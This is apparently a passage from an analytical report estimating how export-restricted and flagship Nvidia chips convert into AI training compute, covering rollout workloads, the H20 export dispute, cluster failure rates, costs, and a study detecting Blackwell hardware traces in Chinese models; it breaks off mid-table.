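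Other teams divide their chips in similar proportions. *OrchestrRL* (2026) assigns 40 of 72 H800s, or 56%, to generating rollouts. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trains a model to operate computers, splits 512 H200s evenly between rollouts and updates. Rollouts take a larger share for mathematics problems with long written answers. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists costs per token for H800s that imply rollouts take about 78% of the chip time.

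These are shares of time. Rollouts account for a much smaller share of the arithmetic, about a quarter, because generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. An analyst who counts only operations would underestimate how many chips rollouts occupy.

Published figures for reinforcement learning's share of all training are scarce and low. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning out of about 53,000, or 1.4%. That project continued the training of an existing model, and its total leaves out discarded runs and experiments. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 0.2% of the model's GPU-hours. The full Qwen-CUA run took 61,440 H200-hours, about 2% of the number of H800-hours in V3's pre-training. None of these figures shows the current share at leading laboratories, so an estimate for a frontier programme has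 to assume a share and test several values.

### Systems that put rollouts on H20s

Reinforcement learning is easier to split between different kinds of chips than pre-training is. The chips that generate text only have to send finished texts to the chips that train the model and receive updated parameters back, so the two groups can be in different buildings or cities.

*StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran rollouts for a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 H20s in one data centre and updates on H800s in another. This gave 1.23 to 1.31 times the throughput of an all-H800 setup for the same hardware cost. The paper reports that sending a 72-billion-parameter model over the 80-gigabit link between the sites takes less than 10 seconds, under 2% of a training step. In BF16 the transfer would take at least 14 seconds, which is still a small part of the step.

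StreamRL keeps both groups of chips busy by having the H20s generate the next batch with slightly outdated parameters while the H800s process the last one. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, scores rose almost exactly as they did with current parameters.

AReaL-Hex compared three clusters of roughly equal cost: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mix of 24 of each. The mixed cluster was at least 1.49 times as fast as either of the others. That made it equivalent to about 48 H800s, so its 24 H20s added nearly as much speed as another 24 H800s would have. Across all its tests, on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, mixed clusters were 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone.

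Dividing the paper's rental prices, $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, by its costs per token gives the speed of each chip. An H20 generated rollouts at about 95% of an H800's speed but did updates at only 11%, which is lower than the ratio of the chips' peak speeds. Yan and colleagues found that large groups of H20s scaled poorly, and their servers exchanged data at only 5 GB/s. They also list the H800 with the specifications of its PCIe version, which are lower than those of the SXM version. If they used the PCIe version, the H20 would compare less well with an SXM H800.

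RollArt found that the H20's value depends on the task. It compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same:

- On mathematics problems with few turns and long answers, the H20s took 49 to 79% of the H800s' time. Each H20 did 42 to 68% of an H800's work.
- On a game with many short turns, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time. Each H20 did as little as 18% of an H800's work.

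Each turn in a game or a long software task gives the model new text to read, which H20s do poorly. As developers train models to act as agents over dozens of turns, H20s may lose some of their value for rollouts. Gao and colleagues therefore send tasks with many turns to H800s and tasks with long answers to H20s. Their system cut training time by a factor of 1.31 to 2.05 relative to other systems, partly through better scheduling. Alibaba ran it for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

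*Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that spreads rollouts over H800s and two weaker accelerators, the BI-V150 and the A910X. Short texts finish early, so a chip that began with a large batch ends up generating only a few very long texts, for which memory bandwidth matters most. The system moves these to the chips with the most bandwidth and refills the others with short texts, which raised throughput by up to 48%. Shrinking batches probably also help explain why H20s compare better in some rollout tests than in large-batch serving.

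### The dispute over selling H20s

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress argued that the H20 had become a serious gap in the export controls. It reasoned that the government based the 2023 limits on arithmetic performance because inference then played little part in developing frontier models. Developers now use inference to generate training data and rollouts, and to let finished models reason for longer. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock.

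The institute also argued that each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have produced a chip for an American buyer. It proposed either limiting memory bandwidth or controlling any data-centre chip packaged with memory that is already restricted when sold separately. Soon afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the H20 needed a licence.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, argued against such restrictions, saying they shut American companies out of a large market and push Chinese customers towards Huawei, which then earns the money to improve its own chips. The Trump administration similarly said that American companies should build the world's AI infrastructure. Supporters of sales could also point out that the H20 is far weaker than the chips American developers use.

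John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), rejected that last comparison in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. He argued that the H20 should be judged against the chips China can make in quantity. He cited a US official's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, and proposed a limit that would stay slightly above the level of Chinese chips.

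The measurements support a weaker version of the institute's argument. The H20 is slower than the H100 in large-batch inference, so the 20% claim doesn't hold in general. But an H20 that generates rollouts at half the speed of an H800 is still more than three times as fast as its TPP suggests, and the 2023 rule didn't account for that.

The supply figures weaken Nvidia's argument in the short term, since Huawei could not have replaced 1.3 million H20s with 200,000 chips. Over several years, Nvidia's lost sales could help Huawei grow. But China's later ban on H20 imports suggests that Beijing would favour domestic chips even if Washington allowed sales.

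### What an H20 is worth if half the compute goes to rollouts

Suppose a programme would spend 100 hours on an H800, with 50 on rollouts and 50 on pre-training and updates. An H20 does pre-training and updates at about 22% of an H800's speed. For rollouts with long answers, results range from about 40 to 95%, so 60% is a reasonable middle value.

> Rollouts: 50 ÷ 0.60 = 83 hours
>
> Everything else: 50 ÷ 0.22 = 227 hours
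>
> Total: 310 hours, so the H20 is worth 100 ÷ 310 = 32% of an H800

Averaging 60% and 22% would give 41%, which is too high because the H20 spends most of its time on the work it does slowly. Even if it generated rollouts instantly, the remaining 227 hours of work would limit it to 44%.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares. The columns show how fast an H20 writes rollouts compared with an H800.

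| Share of H800 time spent on rollouts | 40% as fast | 60% as fast | 95% as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 23% | 24% |
| 25% | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| 50% | 28% | 32% | 36% |
| 75% | 33% | 42% | 52% |

Spending half of all compute on rollouts is an extreme assumption. Rollouts take roughly 50 to 80% of the time in reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning would need to take more than 60% of the whole programme's compute. If reinforcement learning takes half, rollouts take 25 to 40% of the total, and an H20 is worth 26 to 29% of an H800 at the middle speed.

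A cluster of only H20s may do worse than this. In AReaL-Hex's tests, such clusters ran reinforcement learning at about half the speed of H800 clusters that cost the same. Given the prices used, each H20 was 17% as fast as an H800 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 23% as fast for the 14-billion-parameter one. Larger models and faster networks should bring the result closer to the table's figures.

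H20s are worth much more to a programme that also has H800s. With 1,000 of each, running the full mix of work separately on both groups would give the equivalent of 1,320 H800s. If the H20s only generate rollouts, they contribute the equivalent of 600 H800s, and the total rises to 1,600. This works up to about 1,670 H20s for every 1,000 H800s, the point at which the H20s can generate all the rollouts. Any more would have to do pre-training or updates, where each is worth only 22% of an H800.

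## Converting a stock of chips into usable training compute

To convert a stock of chips into training compute, an analyst needs to know how many operations per second each kind of chip completes in a real training run. That speed depends on the model, so speeds are comparable only when the chips train the same one. DeepSeek-V3 is the best model available for this comparison, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s and Nvidia has since used it to benchmark its flagship chips.

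### The DeepSeek-V3 yardstick

The March 2026 figures come from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. The later figures come from the June and August releases of *Performance*, a table that Nvidia updates along with its training software.

| Chip | Source | Chips in test | Tokens per second per chip | TFLOPS per chip | Speed relative to H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
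| H800 | DeepSeek | 2,048 | 1,542 | 385 | 1.0 |
| H100 | Nvidia, March 2026 | 1,024 | 1,412 | 368 | 0.9 |
| GB200 | Nvidia, March 2026 | 256 | 4,020 | 1,048 | 2.6 |
| GB300 | Nvidia, March 2026 | 256 | 4,730 | 1,233 | 3.1 |
| B300 | Nvidia, June 2026 | 256 | 3,541 | 920 | 2.3 |
| GB200 | Nvidia, August 2026 | 256 | 4,912 | 1,276 | 3.2 |
| GB300 | Nvidia, August 2026 | 256 | 6,288 | 1,635 | 4.1 |

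Dividing operations per second by tokens per second shows whether the two companies count operations the same way. The result is 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek and 261 billion for Nvidia, whose figure includes the extra module that predicts further tokens. The archive of NVIDIA's *Performance* also lists runs without that module, and these come to 250 billion. In one, each GB300 processed 4,357 tokens per second at 1,088 TFLOPS. Both companies therefore leave out the half of the attention matrix that the model never needs. DeepSeek also used the extra module in training, so its chips may have done 4% more arithmetic than it counted.

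Nvidia's results also slightly overstate the performance to expect in practice, because its tests force the router to send every expert the same number of tokens. Real routers distribute tokens less evenly, which can leave some chips waiting for overloaded ones.

#### Slower links cost little on this model

DeepSeek's H800s processed 9% more tokens per second than Nvidia's H100s, although the H100 has more than twice the NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek wrote its software for one model and one cluster, and the same engineers would probably have got at least as much throughput from H100s. Still, the slower links reduced V3's training speed so little that good software more than made up for the loss.

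The H100 also runs into the network limit that DeepSeek designed around. Nvidia spread each layer's experts over 64 H100s in eight servers and found that traffic between servers would take nearly half of each step with the standard exchange method.

#### Most of the gap to the flagship is a chip generation

A GB300 trains DeepSeek's V3 about four times as fast as an H800, and its lead over the unrestricted H100 is slightly larger. Its BF16 peak is only 2.5 times the H800's, so the rest of the speedup comes from better utilisation. The GB300 reached 65% of its BF16 peak in August, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's H800s.

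Much of the GB300's improvement comes from the rack. NVLink connects 72 chips in a GB300 system, so the experts' traffic can stay on NVLink, but it connects only eight in a B300 server, where the traffic often has to leave it. The two chips' peak throughput differs by about 11%, yet the GB300 trained V3 79% faster than the B300 in Nvidia's June tests. The B300 was 2.3 times as fast as the H800, almost exactly the ratio of their peaks. Nvidia may also have put more work into tuning the rack version.

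More memory helps too. In the March tests, Nvidia could train V3 on GB200s with half as many pipeline stages as on H100s, and with much less recomputation, because it had 192 GB of memory per chip.

Software has widened the gap since launch. Nvidia reports that GB300s became 1.5 times as fast on V3 in six months without hardware changes. The H100, a much older product, gained only 9% between Nvidia's September 2025 release and the March report. An estimate based on a new chip's first benchmarks will therefore soon be too low.

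Vera Rubin has succeeded the GB300 as NVIDIA's newest flagship. Its first training benchmarks, published in November 2026, show up to twice the GB300's performance (NVIDIA, 2026). If training V3 sped up that much, an H800 would do about an eighth as much work as the new chip.

#### A dense model as a second yardstick

Nvidia's June figures for Llama 3.1 405B are 822 TFLOPS for the H100 and 2,646 for the GB300, both in FP8. The GB300's throughput is 3.2 times the H100's, or 4.3 times if the GB300 runs in FP4 instead. Nvidia's claim of "more than 4x" for this model in an industry benchmark is consistent with the FP4 result.

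The H100 does more than twice as many operations per second on Llama as on V3. Two programmes with identical chips can therefore do very different amounts of computation, and the one that does less may still have the better model, because MoE models need fewer operations to reach the same performance.

### A worked example: 10²⁶ operations in 120 days

Suppose a programme wants to train one model with 10²⁶ operations in 120 days. That is 27 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

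> 120 days = 10.4 million seconds
>
> 10²⁶ ÷ 10.4 million = 9.65 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, on average

If the cluster is running 95% of the time, it has to do 1.02 × 10¹⁹ operations per second while it runs. Dividing that rate by the speed of each chip gives the number of chips needed.

| Chip | TFLOPS per chip, low to high | Share of BF16 peak | Chips needed, high to low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
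| GB300 | 860–1,635 | 34–65% | 6,200–11,800 |
| H800 | 276–386 | 28–39% | 26,300–36,800 |
| H20 | 55–96 | 37–65% | 106,000–185,000 |
| RTX 4090D | 12–48 | 8–33% | 212,000–846,000 |

The calculation assumes an MoE model like V3, a cluster that does nothing else for the 120 days, and chips that work as fast in a large cluster as in a small one. FP8 is necessary for the high speeds. The speeds themselves come from the following sources:

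- **GB300:** The high figure is Nvidia's August benchmark. The low one is close to the 858 TFLOPS that Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, reached on B300s with a model of 1.2 trillion parameters.
- **H800:** DeepSeek's speed on V3 is the high figure, and ByteDance's 27.9% utilisation on 1,440 chips gives the low one.
- **H20:** The range runs from 20% of the low H800 speed to 25% of the high one. A team that hides communication as well as DeepSeek would see the H20's share fall towards 16% in BF16, but FP8 raises it again.
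- **RTX 4090D:** Both figures are upper limits set by the network, for servers that share a 100-gigabit or a 400-gigabit connection among eight cards.

Some teams fall short of even the low GB300 figure. The Beam project averaged about 470 TFLOPS per B300, and at that speed the run would need 21,600 chips.

Gaming cards look better with a dense model. On one with 34 billion parameters, each card would run at about 66 TFLOPS after a deduction for cluster size, and the programme would need 154,000 cards. This case is unrealistic because using 10²⁶ operations to train a model that small would take 490 trillion tokens, 33 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

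For other targets, it is easier to start from the stock. In 120 days, at the high speeds and with the same 95% running time, 1,000 chips complete:

- 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations on GB300s
- 3.8 × 10²⁴ on H800s, about as much as V3 took
- 9.5 × 10²³ on H20s
- 4.7 × 10²³ on RTX 4090Ds

In an ordinary training run that splits the work evenly, every chip waits for the slowest, so an analyst can add up the compute of the chips in a mixed stock only if each kind of chip has its own job or the software gives slower chips less work.

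#### How large is 10²⁶?

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, which also estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that some other models had probably passed 10²⁶ by September 2025, and asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ before June 2027.

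10²⁶ is a fifth of the compute xAI used in a training run it finished in 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out that July, they would now be near 5 × 10²⁷. This is an extrapolation, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could complete that many runs each month at 16-bit speeds. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that site could have done 10²⁶ in about a week. Lee expected the largest site to more than double its capacity by the end of 2026, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027.

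### What happens to utilisation in a larger cluster

Weak chips have a further disadvantage, because a programme needs more of them and large clusters are less efficient.

Part of the loss comes from keeping the batch size fixed as chips are added. Jin and colleagues used a batch of 720 texts on both 240 and 1,440 H800s. Utilisation fell from 32.5% to 27.9%, so six times as many chips gave 5.2 times the throughput.

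Idle time in the pipeline explains this loss. ByteDance split the model into 15 stages, each running on eight chips, so 240 chips formed two pipelines that each processed 360 texts per step, and 1,440 chips formed twelve that each processed 60. In a simple schedule where each text goes through the pipeline separately, idle time adds 14 ÷ 360, or 4%, to the smaller cluster's step and 14 ÷ 60, or 23%, to the larger one's. That predicts a 16% loss of speed per chip, and the measured loss was 14%.

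When Jin and colleagues increased the batch along with the cluster, from 360 texts on 480 chips to 1,080 on 1,440, throughput rose almost in proportion. Nvidia kept 98.5% of its speed per chip on V3 when it went from 256 to 1,024 GB300s. ByteDance has trained a 200-billion-parameter model for months on more than 10,000 chips, and Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* includes a V3 run on 8,192 GB200s. These two runs show that clusters of this size work, but neither company gives the utilisation for its run.

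But the useful batch size is limited. DeepSeek's full batch was about 63 million tokens, or 30,700 per H800. The same batch would give each of 6,200 GB300s about 10,000 tokens, but each of 106,000 H20s fewer than 600, about a seventh of one of DeepSeek's 4,096-token texts. The programme would have to use a much larger batch or split every text between several chips, which adds communication. A model with more active parameters would ease the problem, because each token would take the chips longer to process.

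### Why failures grow with the number of chips

One broken part stops an ordinary training run, so runs that use more chips stop more often. If each chip fails once in several years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have failures 10,000 times as often as a single chip.

Meta's Llama 3 run of 2024 is still the best-documented example. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 419 of the run's 466 interruptions were unexpected, or about one every three hours over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, including 30% from faulty GPUs and 17% from GPU memory.

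That works out at one interruption per 50,700 chip-hours, or 5.8 years for a single chip. At the same rate, the clusters in the worked example would stop this often:

- 6,200 GB300s: every 8 hours
- 26,300 H800s: every 2 hours
- 106,000 H20s: every 29 minutes
- 212,000 RTX 4090Ds: every 14 minutes

Newer work also suggests that large clusters fail often. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first network link failure within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates a 91% chance that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs would break down within three hours, counting only GPU faults.

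Newer chips still have this problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 73 days of logs from a cluster of 504 B200s, where operators repeatedly took some of the same servers out of service. A few bad servers can therefore cause a large share of the trouble, and a programme that finds and replaces them early will do better than the average rate suggests.

#### How much time each failure costs

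After a failure, the operators or their software must detect it, find the faulty part, replace it, restart the job and repeat the work done since the last saved copy of the model. Setting up the connections between 2,048 chips can alone take 1,000 seconds, according to *FFTrainer*. Wan and colleagues put the whole process at several hours to days when engineers have to diagnose the fault by hand.

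ByteDance's own system does far better. At the Llama 3 failure rate, its 9,600-chip job would have stopped every 5.3 hours. The job was productive 97% of the time, so it would have lost about ten minutes per stop. With the same loss per stop, Llama 3 would have been running 95% of the time, consistent with Meta's figure of more than 90%.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* links this ByteDance job to more than 44,000 failures in three months. That would be about one every three minutes, and the job could have stayed 97% productive only if each failure had interrupted it for no more than about five seconds. The count must therefore include many other jobs, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

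With the rate and the time per failure, an analyst can replace the flat 95% in the worked example:

> share of time running = 1 ÷ (1 + number of chips × hours lost per failure ÷ 50,700)

Adding chips to make up for lost time causes more failures, so the number of chips appears on both sides of the calculation. The table gives the result at the high speeds, with ten minutes lost per failure.

| Chip | Chips needed if nothing failed | Share of time running | Chips needed with failures |
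|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 5,900 | 98% | 6,000 |
| H800 | 25,000 | 92% | 27,200 |
| H20 | 100,000 | 67% | 150,000 |
| RTX 4090D | 201,000 | 34% | 592,000 |

An H20 that does 25% of an H800's work while running is worth only 18% of one in a single job of this size. The formula also implies a limit on how much computation one synchronous job can complete in 120 days, however many chips it uses. With ten minutes lost per failure, the limit is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for H20s (less than Grok 4's training took), 1.2 × 10²⁷ for H800s and 5 × 10²⁷ for GB300s.

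These figures assume that every chip fails as often as Meta's H100s did and that every failure stops the entire job, but neither is certain. An H20 uses less power and may last longer, while rebuilt gaming cards may fail sooner. Software that restarts only the affected part of a cluster would raise the ceiling. If each failure set the job back two minutes instead of ten, the programme would need about 108,000 H20s instead of 150,000. Recovery software therefore helps an owner of H20s much more than an owner of GB300s.

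#### Faults that don't stop the run

Some faults slow a run without stopping it. *MCCL* cites a study in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and those caused by hardware can last longer. These slowdowns lower utilisation, so a speed measured over a long run includes their effect, while a short benchmark probably misses it.

A chip can also produce wrong results without any error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed six of Llama 3's interruptions on such silent corruption, and that Google estimated one case every week or two while training Gemini. As with memory errors on gaming cards, each case can waste days of work if nobody notices it early.

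### Power and price per unit of compute

Dividing each chip's power limit, given earlier, by its usable speed gives the energy it needs for a trillion operations. The GB300's limit is 1,400 W, higher than the B300's.

Prices are less certain. Reported Chinese orders of 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion work out to about $12,300 each. Two of the reinforcement learning studies described earlier treat an H800 as costing about three times as much as an H20, which suggests a price of roughly $35,000 for the H800. An ordinary RTX 4090D listed for about $1,800 in 2024. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the GB300, so the table uses an assumed price of $50,000.

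| Chip | Joules per trillion operations | Price per chip | Dollars per usable TFLOPS | Chips for the 10²⁶ run, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 0.9 | $50,000 | $31 | $0.3 billion |
| H800 | 1.8 | $35,000 | $91 | $1.0 billion |
| H20 | 4.2 | $12,300 | $128 | $1.8 billion |
| RTX 4090D | 8.9 | $1,800 | $38 | $1.1 billion |

All of these figures use the high speeds. At the low speeds, the cost per usable TFLOPS rises to $58 for the GB300, $127 for the H800, $224 for the H20 and $150 for the RTX 4090D.

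The assumed price of the GB300 hardly affects the ranking. One GB300 provides more than four times the compute of an H800, so its compute would remain cheaper at any price below about $148,000 per GB300. A programme that can't buy the GB300 pays several times as much for the same compute.

The RTX 4090D is cheap per TFLOPS if you count only the price of the card. Servers, main memory and a 400-gigabit network would add a lot relative to that price, and failures in a very large cluster cancel most of the price advantage. The card can be a bargain for jobs that use a few dozen of them, where failures are rare.

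The H20 costs about 40% more than the H800 per unit of compute before accounting for failures, but this depends on the price ratio. At the hourly costs Ant Group reported for its own hardware, an H20 cost only a fifth as much as a flagship, which would make the H20 slightly cheaper per unit of compute.

Servers and networks also use electricity. SemiAnalysis' figure of 1.37 kW for an H200 and its share of the equipment implies about 670 W beyond the chip itself. Adding the same amount to the H800 and the H20 raises the H20's energy use from 2.3 to 3.1 times the H800's, because a cluster of H20s needs about four times as many chips, each with its own share of the equipment. The 10²⁶ run would use about 310 GWh on H20s and 100 GWh on H800s.

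At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $31 million for the H20s and $10 million for the H800s. If chips last four years, a 120-day run uses up about a twelfth of their value, or roughly $150 million for the H20s and $80 million for the H800s. Electricity is therefore a much smaller cost than the chips, but getting enough of it can still be an obstacle. The 150,000 H20s and their supporting equipment would need about 160 MW at one site, compared with 37 MW for the H800s.

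### Which assumption matters most

The table shows the factor by which the number of chips needed grows when one assumption changes from its favourable to its unfavourable value and the others stay favourable.

| Assumption | GB300 | H800 | H20 | RTX 4090D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip: high to low | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Time lost per failure: 2 to 10 minutes | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
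| Batch: grows with the cluster or stays fixed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first row leaves out failures. The last row applies ByteDance's measured loss to every chip, but a programme that grew from a few thousand H20s to 100,000 while keeping its batch size fixed would lose much more.

Speed per chip matters most for all four. The H800's range is narrow because DeepSeek and ByteDance have both published large training runs. The GB300's range is wider because nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks. The RTX 4090D's speed depends on the network, so finding out what connects the servers is more useful than any further detail about the cards.

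The kind of model matters about as much. On GB300s, Nvidia gets 1.6 times as many operations per second when training Llama 3.1 405B as when training V3, both in FP8, and 2.2 times as many if it trains Llama in FP4. An analyst who doesn't know what a programme is training should give separate estimates for dense and MoE models.

Reinforcement learning has a smaller effect on the conversion. If it takes half of the programme's compute, an H20 is worth 26 to 29% of an H800, compared with the 25% used here.

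### Errors that distort the result

Several mistakes can change an estimate by more than the whole range for an H800:

- **Multiplying the wrong peak by a utilisation figure.** DeepSeek's 39% is a share of the BF16 peak. Applied to the GB300's FP4 peak of about 15,000 TFLOPS, it gives 5,850 TFLOPS, 3.6 times the chip's measured speed on V3.
- **Using a vendor's benchmark for an ordinary team.** Nvidia's 1,635 TFLOPS on the GB300 is 3.5 times what Beam got from the similar B300.
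- **Comparing chips that ran different software.** Nvidia advertises a nearly threefold gain from the GB200 to the GB300 on V3, but compares a new result of 1,648 TFLOPS with an old one of 606. With the June software on both, the GB200 reached 1,292, so the newer chip was only 28% faster.
- **Counting the whole stock as one training cluster.** Companies also need chips for serving users, for experiments and as spares, and some chips sit in different cities. If half the stock is available for the run, the estimate halves.

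## Checking the estimate against models that were trained

Finished models provide a check on these conversions, because the developer's chips must have been able to complete the training in the time available. The check depends on what the developer discloses, which is often very little.

### What the developers disclose

In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. For more than 40% of them, they found no sign of which chips the developer had used. Developers of closed models disclose no more, and Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for only 38% of the notable closed models.

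DeepSeek published the chip type, chip count and GPU-hours for V3. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study of hardware traces in published models, reports that Moonshot AI named the H800 as the chip used for Kimi K2 and K2.5. It lists no such disclosure for the newer DeepSeek and Kimi models, or for recent ones from MiniMax and Ant Group.

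Some developers use Chinese chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, attributes its LongCat-2.0 to "AI ASIC superpods" without naming the maker. Ríos and colleagues found Huawei's Ascend chips in training documentation for only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. Zhipu trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Chinese chips, but it has only 16 billion parameters. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) conclude in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese laboratories often run models on Chinese chips but rarely pre-train large ones on them.

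Post-training is an exception. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a team used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for this step. Post-training takes far less computation than pre-training, so the result doesn't show that the same cluster could have trained the model from scratch.

### The unnamed chip in BaGuaLu-2

The largest cluster described in any of these disclosures has 12,288 chips, and its operators don't name the chip. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BaGuaLu-2*, call it "our vendor's GPU" and give its specifications as 480 TFLOPS in BF16, 64 GB of memory and 400 GB/s links within a server. No downgraded export chip matches them. The H20 has less than a third of that throughput, the H800 has twice as much, and both have more memory. The chip is probably Chinese, but the specifications aren't enough to identify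 its maker.

Zhai and colleagues used the full cluster to train a model with 1,041 billion parameters, 35 billion of them active. They ran a 423-billion-parameter model on only 512 chips. They adapted both designs from Zhipu's GLM family to test training software, so neither result shows how Zhipu trained its own models.

In the largest test, the cluster sustained 2.01 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 164 TFLOPS per chip. That is about 42% of what DeepSeek got from each H800 and well above the 55 to 96 TFLOPS estimated for an H20. A programme with access to this chip could therefore do better than one limited to H20s.

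Scarce memory also made MoE training less efficient in the tests. In about 3% of steps, the router sent so many tokens to some experts that chips could run out of memory, and recovering from each crash took 284 seconds. Settings that prevented crashes reduced utilisation on the 423-billion-parameter model from 30.0% to 24.6%. Zhai and colleagues avoided most of this loss by adjusting memory use during each step.

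### The evidence for Blackwell

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published the group's study on 12 November 2026. The study found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. Exporting these chips to China requires a US licence, and none has been reported.

The method relies on the random numbers assigned to a model's weights before training. A GPU divides the work of generating these numbers among its streaming multiprocessors, so chips with different numbers of multiprocessors arrange the values differently. Training changes the values but leaves some traces of the originals. DePue's group searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting number and layout for ones that reproduce those traces.

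B200s and B300s have 148 multiprocessors, GB200s and GB300s have 152, and the H800 has 132. The table shows the matches and the group's estimates of how many Blackwell chips each training run needed.

| Developer | Model and release date | Matching hardware | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | Hopper | 2,048 (disclosed) |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
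| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Hopper | no estimate |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | Hopper | no estimate |
| MiniMax | M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Hopper | no estimate |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |

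The sixth Blackwell model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, starts from the same random numbers as K3 and may be a further-trained version of it. Among the models the group could read, the newest from Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper.

#### How strong it is

The statistical evidence is very strong. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from chance, and in a search this large, the best coincidental match should reach about 8 sigma. The six models scored between 49 and 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the group reproduced the patterns for V4-Flash and K3 on real Blackwell chips.

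Specially configured AMD hardware could produce the same pattern. The group ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others. Exports of that hardware to China are also restricted, so its use would raise much the same concern.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the traces come from the chip that created the starting values. A company could create those values on one machine and train on another, or switch chips partway through training. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, a mixture that would be compatible with the fingerprint. Still, it would be odd for four companies to prepare their models on Blackwell systems and then do all the training elsewhere.

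US officials had made similar claims before the study appeared. In February, a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). In July, the government said that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Ferreira's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026). The officials published no technical evidence, but their claims and the fingerprints point to the same conclusion.

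Together, this evidence makes it very likely that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their newest models at least partly on Blackwell chips. For MiniMax and Ant Group, the only evidence is the fingerprints. Сизов (2026) points out in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* that the chips may have been in data centres outside China, so using them did not necessarily break US law.

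#### What the fingerprints suggest about the H20

A Hopper match could mean an H800, an H100 SXM or an H200, because all three have the same number of multiprocessors. The H20 should be distinguishable because Nvidia disabled 41% of its cores. If so, none of the models in the table started training on H20s, though developers could still have used them later in training or to generate rollouts.

### Could weaker chips have trained DeepSeek-V4?

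*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives the figures needed to check the estimate. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash has 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Pro and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for V4-Flash.

The table estimates how long training would take without stoppages. In these estimates, the H800 runs at V3's measured speed, the H20 at a fifth to a quarter of that speed, and the GB300 at 2.2 to 4.1 times that speed.

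| Model | 2,048 H800s | 10,000 H20s | 2,048 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 days | 44–55 days | 13–24 days |
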